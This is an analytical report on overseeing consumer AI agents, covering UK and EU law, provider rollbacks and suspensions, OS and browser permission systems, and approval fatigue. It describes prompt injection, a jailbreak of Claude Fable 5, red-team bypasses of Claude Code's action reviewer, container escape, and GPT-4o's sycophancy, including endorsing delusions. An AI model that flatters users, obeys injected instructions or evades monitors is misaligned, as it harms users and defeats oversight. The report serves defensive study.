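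Suppose the family with the wrong tickets lived in Leeds. Meta might have broken consumer law if it had advertised Muse as reliable with dates when it wasn't, failed to disclose a known weakness, or buried a surprising clause about who bears the cost of mistakes. A breach is much harder to find if its advertising was accurate, its warnings clear and its terms fair. The comparison with an employee suggests that Meta should answer for Muse's error much as a travel agency answers for a clerk's. But the parent saw the dates and approved the purchase, and it is unclear whether an unintentional error that she could have spotted counts as misleading her. The CMA would also be unlikely to open a case over one family's flights.

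#### No general duty to watch the agent

The CMA's guidance recommends that businesses check regularly that an agent behaves as intended, have a person actively check its decisions, and act quickly when something goes wrong. The CMA recommends this monitoring as a way to avoid breaking other rules, and the guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes. A supplier would not break consumer law merely by failing to monitor its agent, but it would be liable if the agent misled someone, even if it monitored the agent constantly.

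A possible fine of 10% of turnover gives Meta a strong reason to monitor Muse anyway, but only for faults that could amount to a breach, and many costly mistakes may not be breaches. Human checking is also more realistic for a shop, whose staff can compare refund decisions with the returns policy, than for millions of private agents, each running different errands.

UK financial regulation does include rules on monitoring how customers fare and putting problems right, and authorised firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA expects these firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. By leaving out bank access and financial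 guidance, Meta limits the damage Muse can do to British users, but it probably also keeps most of Muse outside this regime and so has less of a duty to monitor it.

#### No general approval before launch

Meta did not need the CMA's or the ICO's permission to release Muse. In a letter, the regulators urged companies to show before launch that they meet their legal obligations, but they could not make this a condition of sale. Malcolm (2026) wrote for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the regulator will act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy risks. In practice, it will often act after people have started using the product.

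The FCA is the exception, because a company needs its authorisation before starting a regulated activity. This requirement seems to have had the clearest effect on what Muse does in the UK. Meta held back the functions most likely to need authorisation, while the published results of its talks with the CMA and the ICO are a fairer contract and a promise to report. Meta may also have made unannounced changes.

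Requiring approval for every consumer agent would have its own problems. Many agents will do little more than book restaurant tables, which the ICO regards as low-risk. Regulators would also have to decide which updates need a new approval, since an update can give an agent access to more data or remove a confirmation step without changing the product's name or purpose. The regulators currently leave that assessment to companies.

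Companies that work with Muse could fill some of the gap by contract. Legal 500 recommends that a business connecting to an outside agent specify what the agent may do, require notice or approval before the agent's supplier adds new functions, and agree who can suspend a feature. A retailer might let Muse check an order's status but insist on testing it before allowing it to request refunds. Such terms would give the retailer some say over Muse's development, though the retailer would put its own protection first.

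### Advice to check the settings

The regulators also asked users to do some of the oversight. The CMA strongly encourages people to check an agent's settings at sign-up and regularly afterwards, and its joint tips with the ICO recommend starting with the most limited mode. Users should find out whether a permission covers one task or continues, and they need not connect every account the agent suggests, according to Infobae's *El regulador de datos del Reino Unido advirtió a las empresas* (2026). They should also check whether the company may use their information to train AI, a setting that is on by default in Muse. The FCA suggests approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. Meta's checklist for Muse users gives much the same advice.

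This is consistent with holding the supplier responsible. Under the CMA's reading of the law, the supplier must explain the risks and provide easy-to-use controls, and the user decides how much risk to accept. Many people would probably be cautious anyway. Lewis Silkin cites a survey from a DRCF report in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

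Even so, the parent could have followed nearly all of the regulators' advice, connecting only her email and approving the purchase herself, and still bought tickets for the wrong week. The most relevant item on Meta's checklist is "Check its output". Here that means comparing the agent's dates with the school's, which depends on users reading what they approve. She could better judge when to check if she knew how often Muse misreads dates. Meta is best placed to find that out, and the CMA's requirement that suppliers disclose an agent's limitations could reasonably cover this error rate.

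The regulators have also set up an online form where people can report their experiences with Muse or any other agent. This gives them some evidence that does not pass through Meta, though only about problems that users notice. A family will notice if its agent books tickets for the wrong week, but it may never learn that the agent told a shop more than the shop needed to know.

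## How providers update, suspend and withdraw AI systems already in use

Monitoring an agent helps a household only if someone acts on the results. Suppose that after Muse had been in use in the UK for a month, users' complaints and Meta's records showed that it often treats last year's emails as current. The parent with the wrong tickets could check dates more carefully or delete the app, but Meta could change how every Muse behaves, because they all run on Meta's computers.

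### From a changed rule to a withdrawn product

The table lists a provider's main options, roughly from mild to severe.

| Step | Example | What it prevents | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rules on the server | Make Muse check an email's date before it offers to book | The same mistake from then on | Bookings already made |
| Replace the model | Go back to the previous version | Faults that came with the new model | Whatever the agent did while the new model ran |
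| Switch off a tool or connector | Block payments or access to email | Every action through that tool, good or bad | Payments made and emails sent |
| End a session | Halt one task while it is running | The remaining steps | Completed steps, such as an outbound flight with no return |
| Close an account | Shut down one user's agent | Everything that agent would have done next | Its earlier orders and messages, and the user may lose the record of them |
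| Withdraw the product | Shut down everyone's agent | Everything, for every user | The same, for every user |

The order is only rough, because a step that is mild for each person can still affect millions. A new rule that makes Muse ask one more question might slightly annoy every user, while closing an account matters a great deal to one person.

None of these steps gets the family's money back, but a provider that acts quickly can still limit the harm to other users. Meta could search its logs for bookings that relied on an old email and warn those users while some of them could still cancel. If it only corrected the fault, some might not find out until they reached the airport.

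Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If Meta ended every session when some agents had booked an outbound flight but not the return, those agents' users would be left with an incomplete booking. Meta could avoid this by letting agents finish what they had started, or by pausing them just before their next payment. Either would be the wrong choice if the agents were sending people's bank details to strangers, because an incomplete booking would do less harm.

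### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI used two of the milder steps in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively agreeable. The episode shows how fast a provider can reverse a change in a model's behaviour, but because ChatGPT was mostly giving answers, it does not show what an agent might have done in the meantime.

During training, OpenAI scores the model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger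 and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it endorsed delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025).

OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

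The user trial gives reason to doubt that consumers will oversee their own agents, since people approved of the faulty version because the fault was pleasant. An agent trained on users' approval might similarly learn to agree that a more expensive hotel is a good idea, and the company might then count the purchase as a success.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the update's effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Tuesday 29 April that free users had the old version back and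 paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI's rollback was quick, but conditions were favourable. The company still had the earlier version, ran the model on its own servers, and had users who could see the fault and complain at once. If an agent booked families tickets for the wrong week, they might not notice for months, and even a one-day rollback would come long after most of the bad bookings.

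OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it made sensible but voluntary commitments to block launches over behaviour problems, even when other measures look good, and to tell users about small updates as well as large ones.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government ordered it to end access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of partners could use. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time,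 so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order, made on national security grounds, was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

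Anthropic argues that this did not justify a suspension. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also says that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. It is hard to judge whether the order was reasonable, because this is one party's account and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

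The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, a little over 18 days after the suspension began. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an agent built on Fable 5 might switch models halfway through a task.

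#### What users lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most people could carry on with a weaker one. Many had bought or upgraded a subscription to use Fable 5, according to the Vietnamese outlet VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, which drew on users' posts. Anthropic offered partial refunds only to people who had paid between 9 and 14 June, and some Americans said they had received nothing. Customers in the EU seem to have done better because EU law lets consumers withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, though Anthropic reduces these refunds according to use. These reports are weak evidence of how most customers fared, since people who post about refunds are often the ones who had trouble.

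When Claude Fable 5 came back, subscribers got fewer days of included use than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. From 20 July, subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay by usage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. The government had no part in that change. Providers can use their control over a system to save money as well as to suspend it for safety.

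Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products also faced interruptions. National Law Review advised them to look for every place their software called the model, including automatic fallbacks. If a small travel company had built the family's agent on Fable 5, the agent might have stopped working on a Friday evening, and neither the family nor the travel company would have had any say.

OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, and users protested. OpenAI had observed in 2025 that many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so some users plausibly lost something important to them. But the protests do not show how many people were worse off. Attachment to a model also does not prove that it was good for someone, since users in OpenAI's trial had liked the over-agreeable version too.

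With an agent, the loss may be more practical. A man who can no longer manage his own paperwork might depend on an agent to pay the electricity bill, and he might not learn that the agent had stopped until the power company wrote to him. Providers can reduce this harm by giving notice, letting users save their records and letting agents finish tasks they have started. In an emergency there may be no time for any of this, which is a good reason to switch off only the faulty tool, if that is enough, rather than withdraw the whole agent.

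### Where the provider's power ends

OpenAI and Anthropic could act because people used their models over the internet. After the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody can roll back an open-source model this way. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but anyone who has downloaded the old version can keep using it and pass it on.

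When a user runs an agent such as OpenClaw herself, the model provider can cut off her access to the model but cannot remove the agent. Suppose the parent runs OpenClaw on her laptop with one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic closes her account. The agent stops because it needs a model to choose its next step. But the program stays on her laptop and keeps its access to her email, and she can connect it to another company's model the same day. If she has already set up a second model as a backup, the agent may continue with little interruption.

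If she has downloaded an open-weight model as well, no company can switch it off. This also protects her, because an order like the one against Fable 5 would not have interrupted an agent that ran entirely on her laptop, and no company could move her model to a more expensive plan. But she gives up company repairs too, and whether she is better off depends mostly on whether she would notice a fault and know how to fix it.

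### The EU duty to keep a digital service working

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), repairing a faulty digital service for a consumer is partly a legal duty. Member states have had to apply the Directive since January 2022. It covers contracts in which a business supplies digital content or a digital service to a consumer, including those where the consumer pays no money but provides personal data that the business uses for something beyond supplying the service or complying with the law. By default, Meta may use people's information from Muse to train AI, so the Directive would probably apply to Muse in Ireland even if Muse were free.

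The service must do what the contract promises and perform as a consumer can reasonably expect, taking the supplier's advertising into account. If the contract runs over time, the service must meet this standard throughout. The supplier must tell the consumer about any updates needed to meet it, including security updates, and must supply them. If she complains, the supplier must either prove that the service met the standard or repair it free of charge within a reasonable time. If it does neither, she can cancel or, if she paid, get some of her money back.

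It is debatable whether misreading a date breaches this standard. One mistake in hundreds of tasks might be normal for this kind of product. But Meta suggests that people use Muse to keep track of the school calendar, and a parent could reasonably expect a service advertised for that purpose to get the year right. A general warning that Muse makes mistakes would not protect Meta from this argument. A supplier is allowed to fall below the expected standard only if it specifically told the consumer about the shortcoming and she expressly and separately accepted it when she signed up.

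Even if she won, her remedy would be an improved version of Muse. The Directive leaves compensation for the tickets to national law, and users who pay nothing cannot get a price reduction. A claim by one family therefore puts little pressure on Meta. Member states must also let at least one kind of organisation, such as a consumer association or a public authority, take action to enforce the rules, which is more likely to affect how Meta maintains the service.

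The Directive makes the company that contracts with the consumer responsible, even when someone else is at fault. A travel company that rented its model would owe the family a repair it might be unable to make. It could claim against the model provider under national law, or switch to another model.

#### Limits on changing the service

The Directive also limits changes that go beyond keeping the service up to standard. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the supplier must tell her clearly about the change. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the supplier must normally warn her in advance, and she has 30 days to end the contract free of charge. She does not have this right if she can keep the old version at no additional cost and it still works properly.

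OpenAI's unannounced update to GPT-4o may have broken these rules for subscribers in the EU, if it went beyond what was needed to keep ChatGPT up to standard. The rollback is easier to defend, since it repaired a fault. The suspension of Fable 5 is harder to reconcile with the rules, because losing the best model in a subscription could well count as more than a minor change, and Anthropic could not give advance notice of an order that took effect immediately. The Directive's rules on changes have no exception for emergencies, though national contract law might excuse the company.

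This matters for supervision because a provider may need to restrict an agent within hours. If Meta found that Muse was leaking bank details, switching off its access to email would probably count as keeping the service secure, so the limits on changes would not apply. A precaution such as a cap on every purchase is harder to classify, because it restricts a feature that works. But the main risk to Meta would be losing some users, which should not deter it from a precaution it thinks necessary.

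### The Cyber Resilience Act and security faults

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It concerns security, so it would not cover an agent's accidental error about a date, but it would be relevant if criminals hid instructions in emails that made an agent forward a family's bank letters.

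Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). They file these through one online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). They must also tell affected users, and the duty covers products already on sale (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*).

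The duty to deal with vulnerabilities, including through security updates, comes later. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must do so for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifespan if that is shorter, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. The duty will apply to products already on sale by then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Before that date, a company could report a flaw in its agent on time and leave it unfixed without breaching the Cyber Resilience Act, though the Directive on digital services might already require a fix.

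Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how people access it. Under guidance that the Commission published on 27 July 2026, phone apps and browser extensions count as products, according to the law firm CMS. Web applications that people use only through a browser generally do not, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard. The Act also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the manufacturer is responsible for the service and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act would therefore probably cover both Muse's app and the remote computer behind it. It may not cover a model that a travel company rents, because it excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

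| Agent | Directive on digital services | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent with a phone app | Covered if the user pays, or if the supplier uses her data for other purposes | App covered; the supplier's own cloud service usually covered too |
| Agent used only through a website | Same as above | Generally not covered |
| Agent supplied as part of a phone or smart speaker | Not covered if it comes under the sales contract for the device | Covered |
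| Free open-source agent, such as a self-run OpenClaw | Not covered if the developer uses no personal data except to improve the software's security or compatibility | Not covered if the developer does not make money from it |

Some open-source projects will have lighter duties. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, must report exploited vulnerabilities from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty would not give them power over copies on people's laptops.

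If the misread dates breached the Directive, Meta would have to correct Muse and tell users about the update. If criminals had exploited a security flaw, the Cyber Resilience Act would require Meta to notify the people affected. But for an ordinary mistake, neither law clearly requires Meta to search its logs and warn families who may already have tickets for the wrong week, although such a warning might save them more money than the update. The revised Product Liability Directive might make Meta pay for some kinds of harm that a missing update causes, but only after the harm was done.

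## Permission systems in operating systems and browsers, and why users stop reading prompts

A phone, computer or browser can restrict an agent before its provider notices anything wrong. These systems already limit what ordinary programs can do, and Google and Microsoft are adapting the limits to agents. The limits would have done little to restrict Muse, which runs on Meta's computers. Suppose instead that the parent's agent ran on her own phone or laptop, read the same email from the school and started booking the same wrong week.

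### How a permission system works

An app's developer declares what the app needs, the system asks the user whether to allow it, and the system then enforces the user's answer. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes how this worked on Android in 2011. The developer listed the permissions in a file that came with the app, and the user saw the list just before installing. The user had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. If an app didn't have permission to send text messages, the system blocked it from sending them.

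Android and iOS now mostly ask for permission when an app first needs something, such as the camera, and the user can refuse one request and still use the app. Windows has been looser, since a traditional desktop program can usually open any file its user can open. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (2026) describes a plan to bring phone-style prompts to Windows and let users see and revoke each app's access.

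The advantage of a permission system is that it works even on programs that are badly written or dishonest, but it depends on the user understanding what she is agreeing to.

### One grant, thousands of actions

A torch app that asks for the user's contacts is obviously suspicious. An agent that asks for her mailbox has a good reason, and the same permission lets it find the school's email, answer the bank or delete ten years of messages. Some agents, including Muse, let her grant read and send access separately. Read access still covers thousands of messages, and no permission setting determines which of them the agent should believe. Screen control is even broader, because the agent can press almost anything the user could.

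Developers also can't declare an agent's actions in advance, since the agent chooses them as it goes. It often writes new code for each request, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). Developers can declare only the kinds of access the agent might need, which tend to be broad.

Agents can also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, email or app as if they came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that such text could lead its Gemini assistant to place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send chat messages. Requiring permission to use the app doesn't help, because the user has already given it.

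### What Android, iOS, Windows and Chrome enforce

Some of the new controls are rules that the system enforces in code, so they hold even if the model behaves badly. Others rely on a model detecting that it should stop.

| System | What the system enforces | What depends on a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Android, when Gemini operates apps | Gemini can work only in the apps the user allows | Recognising a purchase or other sensitive step and asking first |
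| iOS | One app cannot operate another; developers choose which actions to offer Siri | Picking the right action and filling in the right details |
| Windows (preview features) | The agent has its own account and needs consent to open the user's main folders | What the agent does with the files and apps it can reach |
| Chrome | Confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites; no direct access to saved passwords | Which sites are relevant, whether an action fits the user's goal, and when a purchase needs approval |

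#### Android and iOS

On Android, Gemini starts to automate a task only when the user tells it to, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*. Google states the limit on apps as a fact, but says only that it has "designed" Gemini to require confirmation before purchases. The user can follow the task in a live view and take over at any point, according to Google's developer blog (2026). Gemini may also hand control back to the user so they can enter a password or payment details.

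Google is adding a record of which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they opened, but it had not given a release date when Android Authority published *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone*. The record would help someone who wonders why her assistant opened her banking app last night, but not a family that discovers the wrong dates a month later.

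9to5Google found text in a test version of the Google app telling users that they are responsible for what Gemini does and should "supervise it closely". Google may have changed this wording before release, but the live view only works as oversight if somebody watches it, and people use agents so that they don't have to watch.

iOS is more restrictive. An ordinary iPhone app can't press buttons in another app, so an outside company's agent has to do most of its work elsewhere, for example in the cloud. Apple's App Intents framework lets developers offer particular actions to Siri, and a developer can make an action wait for the user's confirmation. This leaves much of the decision about when to ask with the shop or airline, which knows its own product but may also want the sale.

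#### Windows

Microsoft has gone furthest in separating the agent from the user. Its Copilot Actions feature runs under its own account instead of the user's, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Windows can therefore record whether the agent or the user opened a file. Windows also gives the agent its own desktop, which limits what the agent can see of the user's desktop.

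Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the settings in the preview version, which are off by default. An agent can ask for access to six folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), and the user can choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow". The choice appears to cover all six together, so an agent given access to find a holiday photo can also reach a tax return saved in Documents. By default, agents can also use any app installed for all users of the computer. Only an administrator can turn the features on, but doing so turns them on for every user, including children.

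In June 2026 Microsoft added an early version of its Execution Containers, which confine an agent within limits that its developer sets and Windows enforces. OpenClaw already uses them, so a self-run agent can have limits that hold when its user isn't watching. In a company, the IT department can require stricter limits than the developer chose through Microsoft's management tools, but a household has neither an IT department nor a deployer. Microsoft is also planning stronger containers because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping from them.

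#### Chrome

According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the browser's agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens a site on a fixed list, which includes banking and medical sites, and before Chrome signs in with a saved password. Both checks are dependable because neither relies on the model's judgment. For purchases and messages, however, the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker promise about the actions a family would care about most.

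Chrome also confines the agent to websites relevant to its task. The agent proposes sites, a separate gating function approves or rejects them, and the browser enforces the result. Enforcement is reliable, but the choice of sites depends on a model's judgment. The design distinguishes sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, though the first version tracked only the second group.

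A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews every action the first one proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, the same critic protects auto browse, Chrome's feature for carrying out tasks on websites. It receives a summary of the action but no raw web content, so a malicious page can't directly mislead it. This restriction also limits how well it can protect the parent. The critic would receive a request to buy flights for the school holiday and a proposal to buy flights in a plausible week. It couldn't detect that the week came from last year's email, because Chrome deliberately withholds that kind of material from it.

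All four systems are much better at restricting where an agent can go than at judging what it does there. To judge its actions, they mostly fall back on asking the user.

### What people did with older warnings

Felt and colleagues tested whether Android users read permission lists. They surveyed 308 people recruited through advertisements in Android apps and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

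Five of the 25 people in the laboratory could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation, and about as many both knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that these people might protect everyone else by writing reviews. Reviews could work against an app that steals every user's contacts, but they work less well for an agent, whose mistakes depend on what is in each person's mailbox.

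The evidence on browser warnings is more hopeful. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox during normal browsing. When the browser warned of malware or a fraudulent site, only 9% to 23% of people continued. But when it could not verify a site's security certificate, 33.0% continued in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

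Akhawe and Felt thought the appearance of Firefox's warning, which showed a policeman, explained only part of its lower click-through rate. They doubted that the number of clicks needed to continue, three in Firefox and one in Chrome, mattered much. Chrome blocked more of the important sites outright, with no option to continue, so its bypassable warnings appeared more often on sites where people might care less. This could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers. Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Someone who avoids one suspicious site but visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same two decisions.

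They also found signs of permission fatigue, in which people approve prompts without reading them as the number of prompts grows. People clicked through the most common type of certificate error fastest, in a median of about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the rarest of the three main types. People also seem to have learned that certificate warnings were often false alarms, while malware warnings were almost always right.

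An agent's approval prompts probably resemble browser certificate warnings. They are frequent, nearly all are harmless, and each one interrupts something the user asked for.

### What users of a coding agent do

The best recent figures come from Anthropic itself and cover Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Most of its users are programmers, so they ought to understand the permission prompts better than a parent booking flights would.

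Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading the prompts, since most of the commands were surely fine, but their settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks completely off.

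Anthropic tested whether people would notice a bad request by hiring 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers had less reason to be careful than real users, because the code wasn't theirs and they lost nothing if it was destroyed. Akhawe and Felt cite a laboratory study of browser warnings in which over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. The absolute rates may therefore be too low. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline within a session, because it was just as artificial at the start.

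People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by the time users had 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

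That may be right for programmers, but I'd be slow to extend it to households.

 

Anyone who had reached 750 sessions had signed up within about the previous five months, so they were opening about five a day. Most interruptions also had little to do with danger. About a third supplied technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A parent who uses an agent twice a week won't develop that kind of instinct, and she can't interrupt an agent that works while she sleeps.

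### A year of prompts in one household

To estimate how many harmful actions inattention lets through, suppose the parent's agent asks for approval ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, and one request in 1,000 is harmful, meaning she would refuse it if she understood it. The daily count and the harmful share are both invented, since nobody publishes the real numbers for households. She would face 3.65 harmful requests a year. Multiplying that by the share she fails to catch gives the number of harmful actions let through, and the table shows the results for the catch rates in Anthropic's study.

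| Who checks | Share caught | Harmful actions let through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A user who reads nearly everything (assumed) | 90% | 0.4 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | 3.0 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3.5 |
| Anthropic's automatic reviewer | 89% | 0.4 |

A fresh tester catches only half an action a year more than a tired one, because neither catches much. Prompts protect this household only if she reads nearly all of them.

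Reading them all may not be worth her time. At 20 seconds each, 3,650 prompts take about 20 hours a year, in which she stops roughly three harmful actions. If each would have cost her €50, she saves about €7.50 per hour of reading. That figure would be much higher if one of the three would have emptied her savings account, but she can't know in advance which prompt that will be. People who click through are often making a reasonable bet, and telling them to be more careful is unlikely to change what they do.

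### Asking less often

The agent could prompt less often by asking only about risky requests. Suppose it asks about the riskiest tenth, so that the parent sees one prompt a day, and this tenth includes 90% of the harmful requests. The other 10% of harmful requests would go ahead without her seeing them.

She stops more harm than before if 0.9 times her new catch rate exceeds her old one. If she used to catch 5%, she only has to catch about 5.6% of the harmful requests she now sees, which seems easy. But if one prompt a day makes her no more alert than a tester at the start of a session, 3.1 harmful actions still get through each year, down from 3.5. To bring that down to 2.0, she would have to catch half of the harmful requests she sees. So asking less often saves her a great deal of time but, on these numbers, prevents only a modest amount of harm. It could even increase harm if the agent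 sorts badly. If only half the harmful requests reached her, she would need to catch 10% of those to stop as much harm as before.

A prompt's content may matter as much as its frequency. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it shows them before starting a task. Some of those plan rejections surely come from taste, not from spotting a danger, but a plan describes the whole job in terms of what the user wanted, and people evidently read it. The screen the parent approved for her booking showed a total, and its only error was the week. A plan could have given the dates and their source, with the date of the school's email beside them.

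Agents could also let users choose how often to be asked for permission, and a proposed EU law would give them that right. Experience with Claude Code suggests that many users would choose to be asked hardly ever, so the default setting would matter more than the choice.

### Caps and delays

A spending cap works even if the user is inattentive. Suppose that a tenth of the harmful actions in the example are payments of €1,000 and the rest cost €20 each. With a tired user, the expected loss is about €410 a year. A cap of €100 per payment reduces it to about €97 at most, even if she is no more careful. The bank, the wallet or the operating system has to enforce the cap, because a malicious web page might get the model to ignore a limit set only in the provider's instructions.

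Under a per-payment cap, an agent could still make ten payments of €100, so a monthly limit is needed as well. Spending caps also don't prevent an email that offends the school or reveals a medical problem. The family's flights would have cost more than any sensible cap, so the parent would have lifted it for that purchase. But she would have had to do so deliberately, and perhaps only three or four times a year, so she might have been willing to check the dates.

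Delays help with mistakes that people notice soon afterwards. An agent might hold each email for an hour, or reserve an order overnight before paying, and show the user a list of what is about to go out. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible, but nearly half of those actions were software work, where most things can be undone. Household agents mostly send messages and buy things, which are often harder to undo. A delay wouldn't suit a taxi or a fare that is about to rise, and it only works if the user checks the list, which people could learn to ignore as they do prompts. But reading one list in the evening takes much less attention than answering ten prompts spread over the day.

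### Letting another model do the checking

Anthropic has gone further with Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts come back. The mode blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site, even if the user wants them.

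Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and said in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as an alternative to isolating the agent, which is safe but takes constant configuration, and to turning off the checks, which is easy but usually unsafe.

In the test with 1,053 people, the reviewer blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught in this test by only 0.6 percentage points, to 89.6%.

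Other evidence is favorable but less clear-cut. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer and got past it 12% of the time, or 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

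Anthropic also commissioned prompt injection tests from another company, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without a reviewer, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The reviewer built into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a larger effect, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

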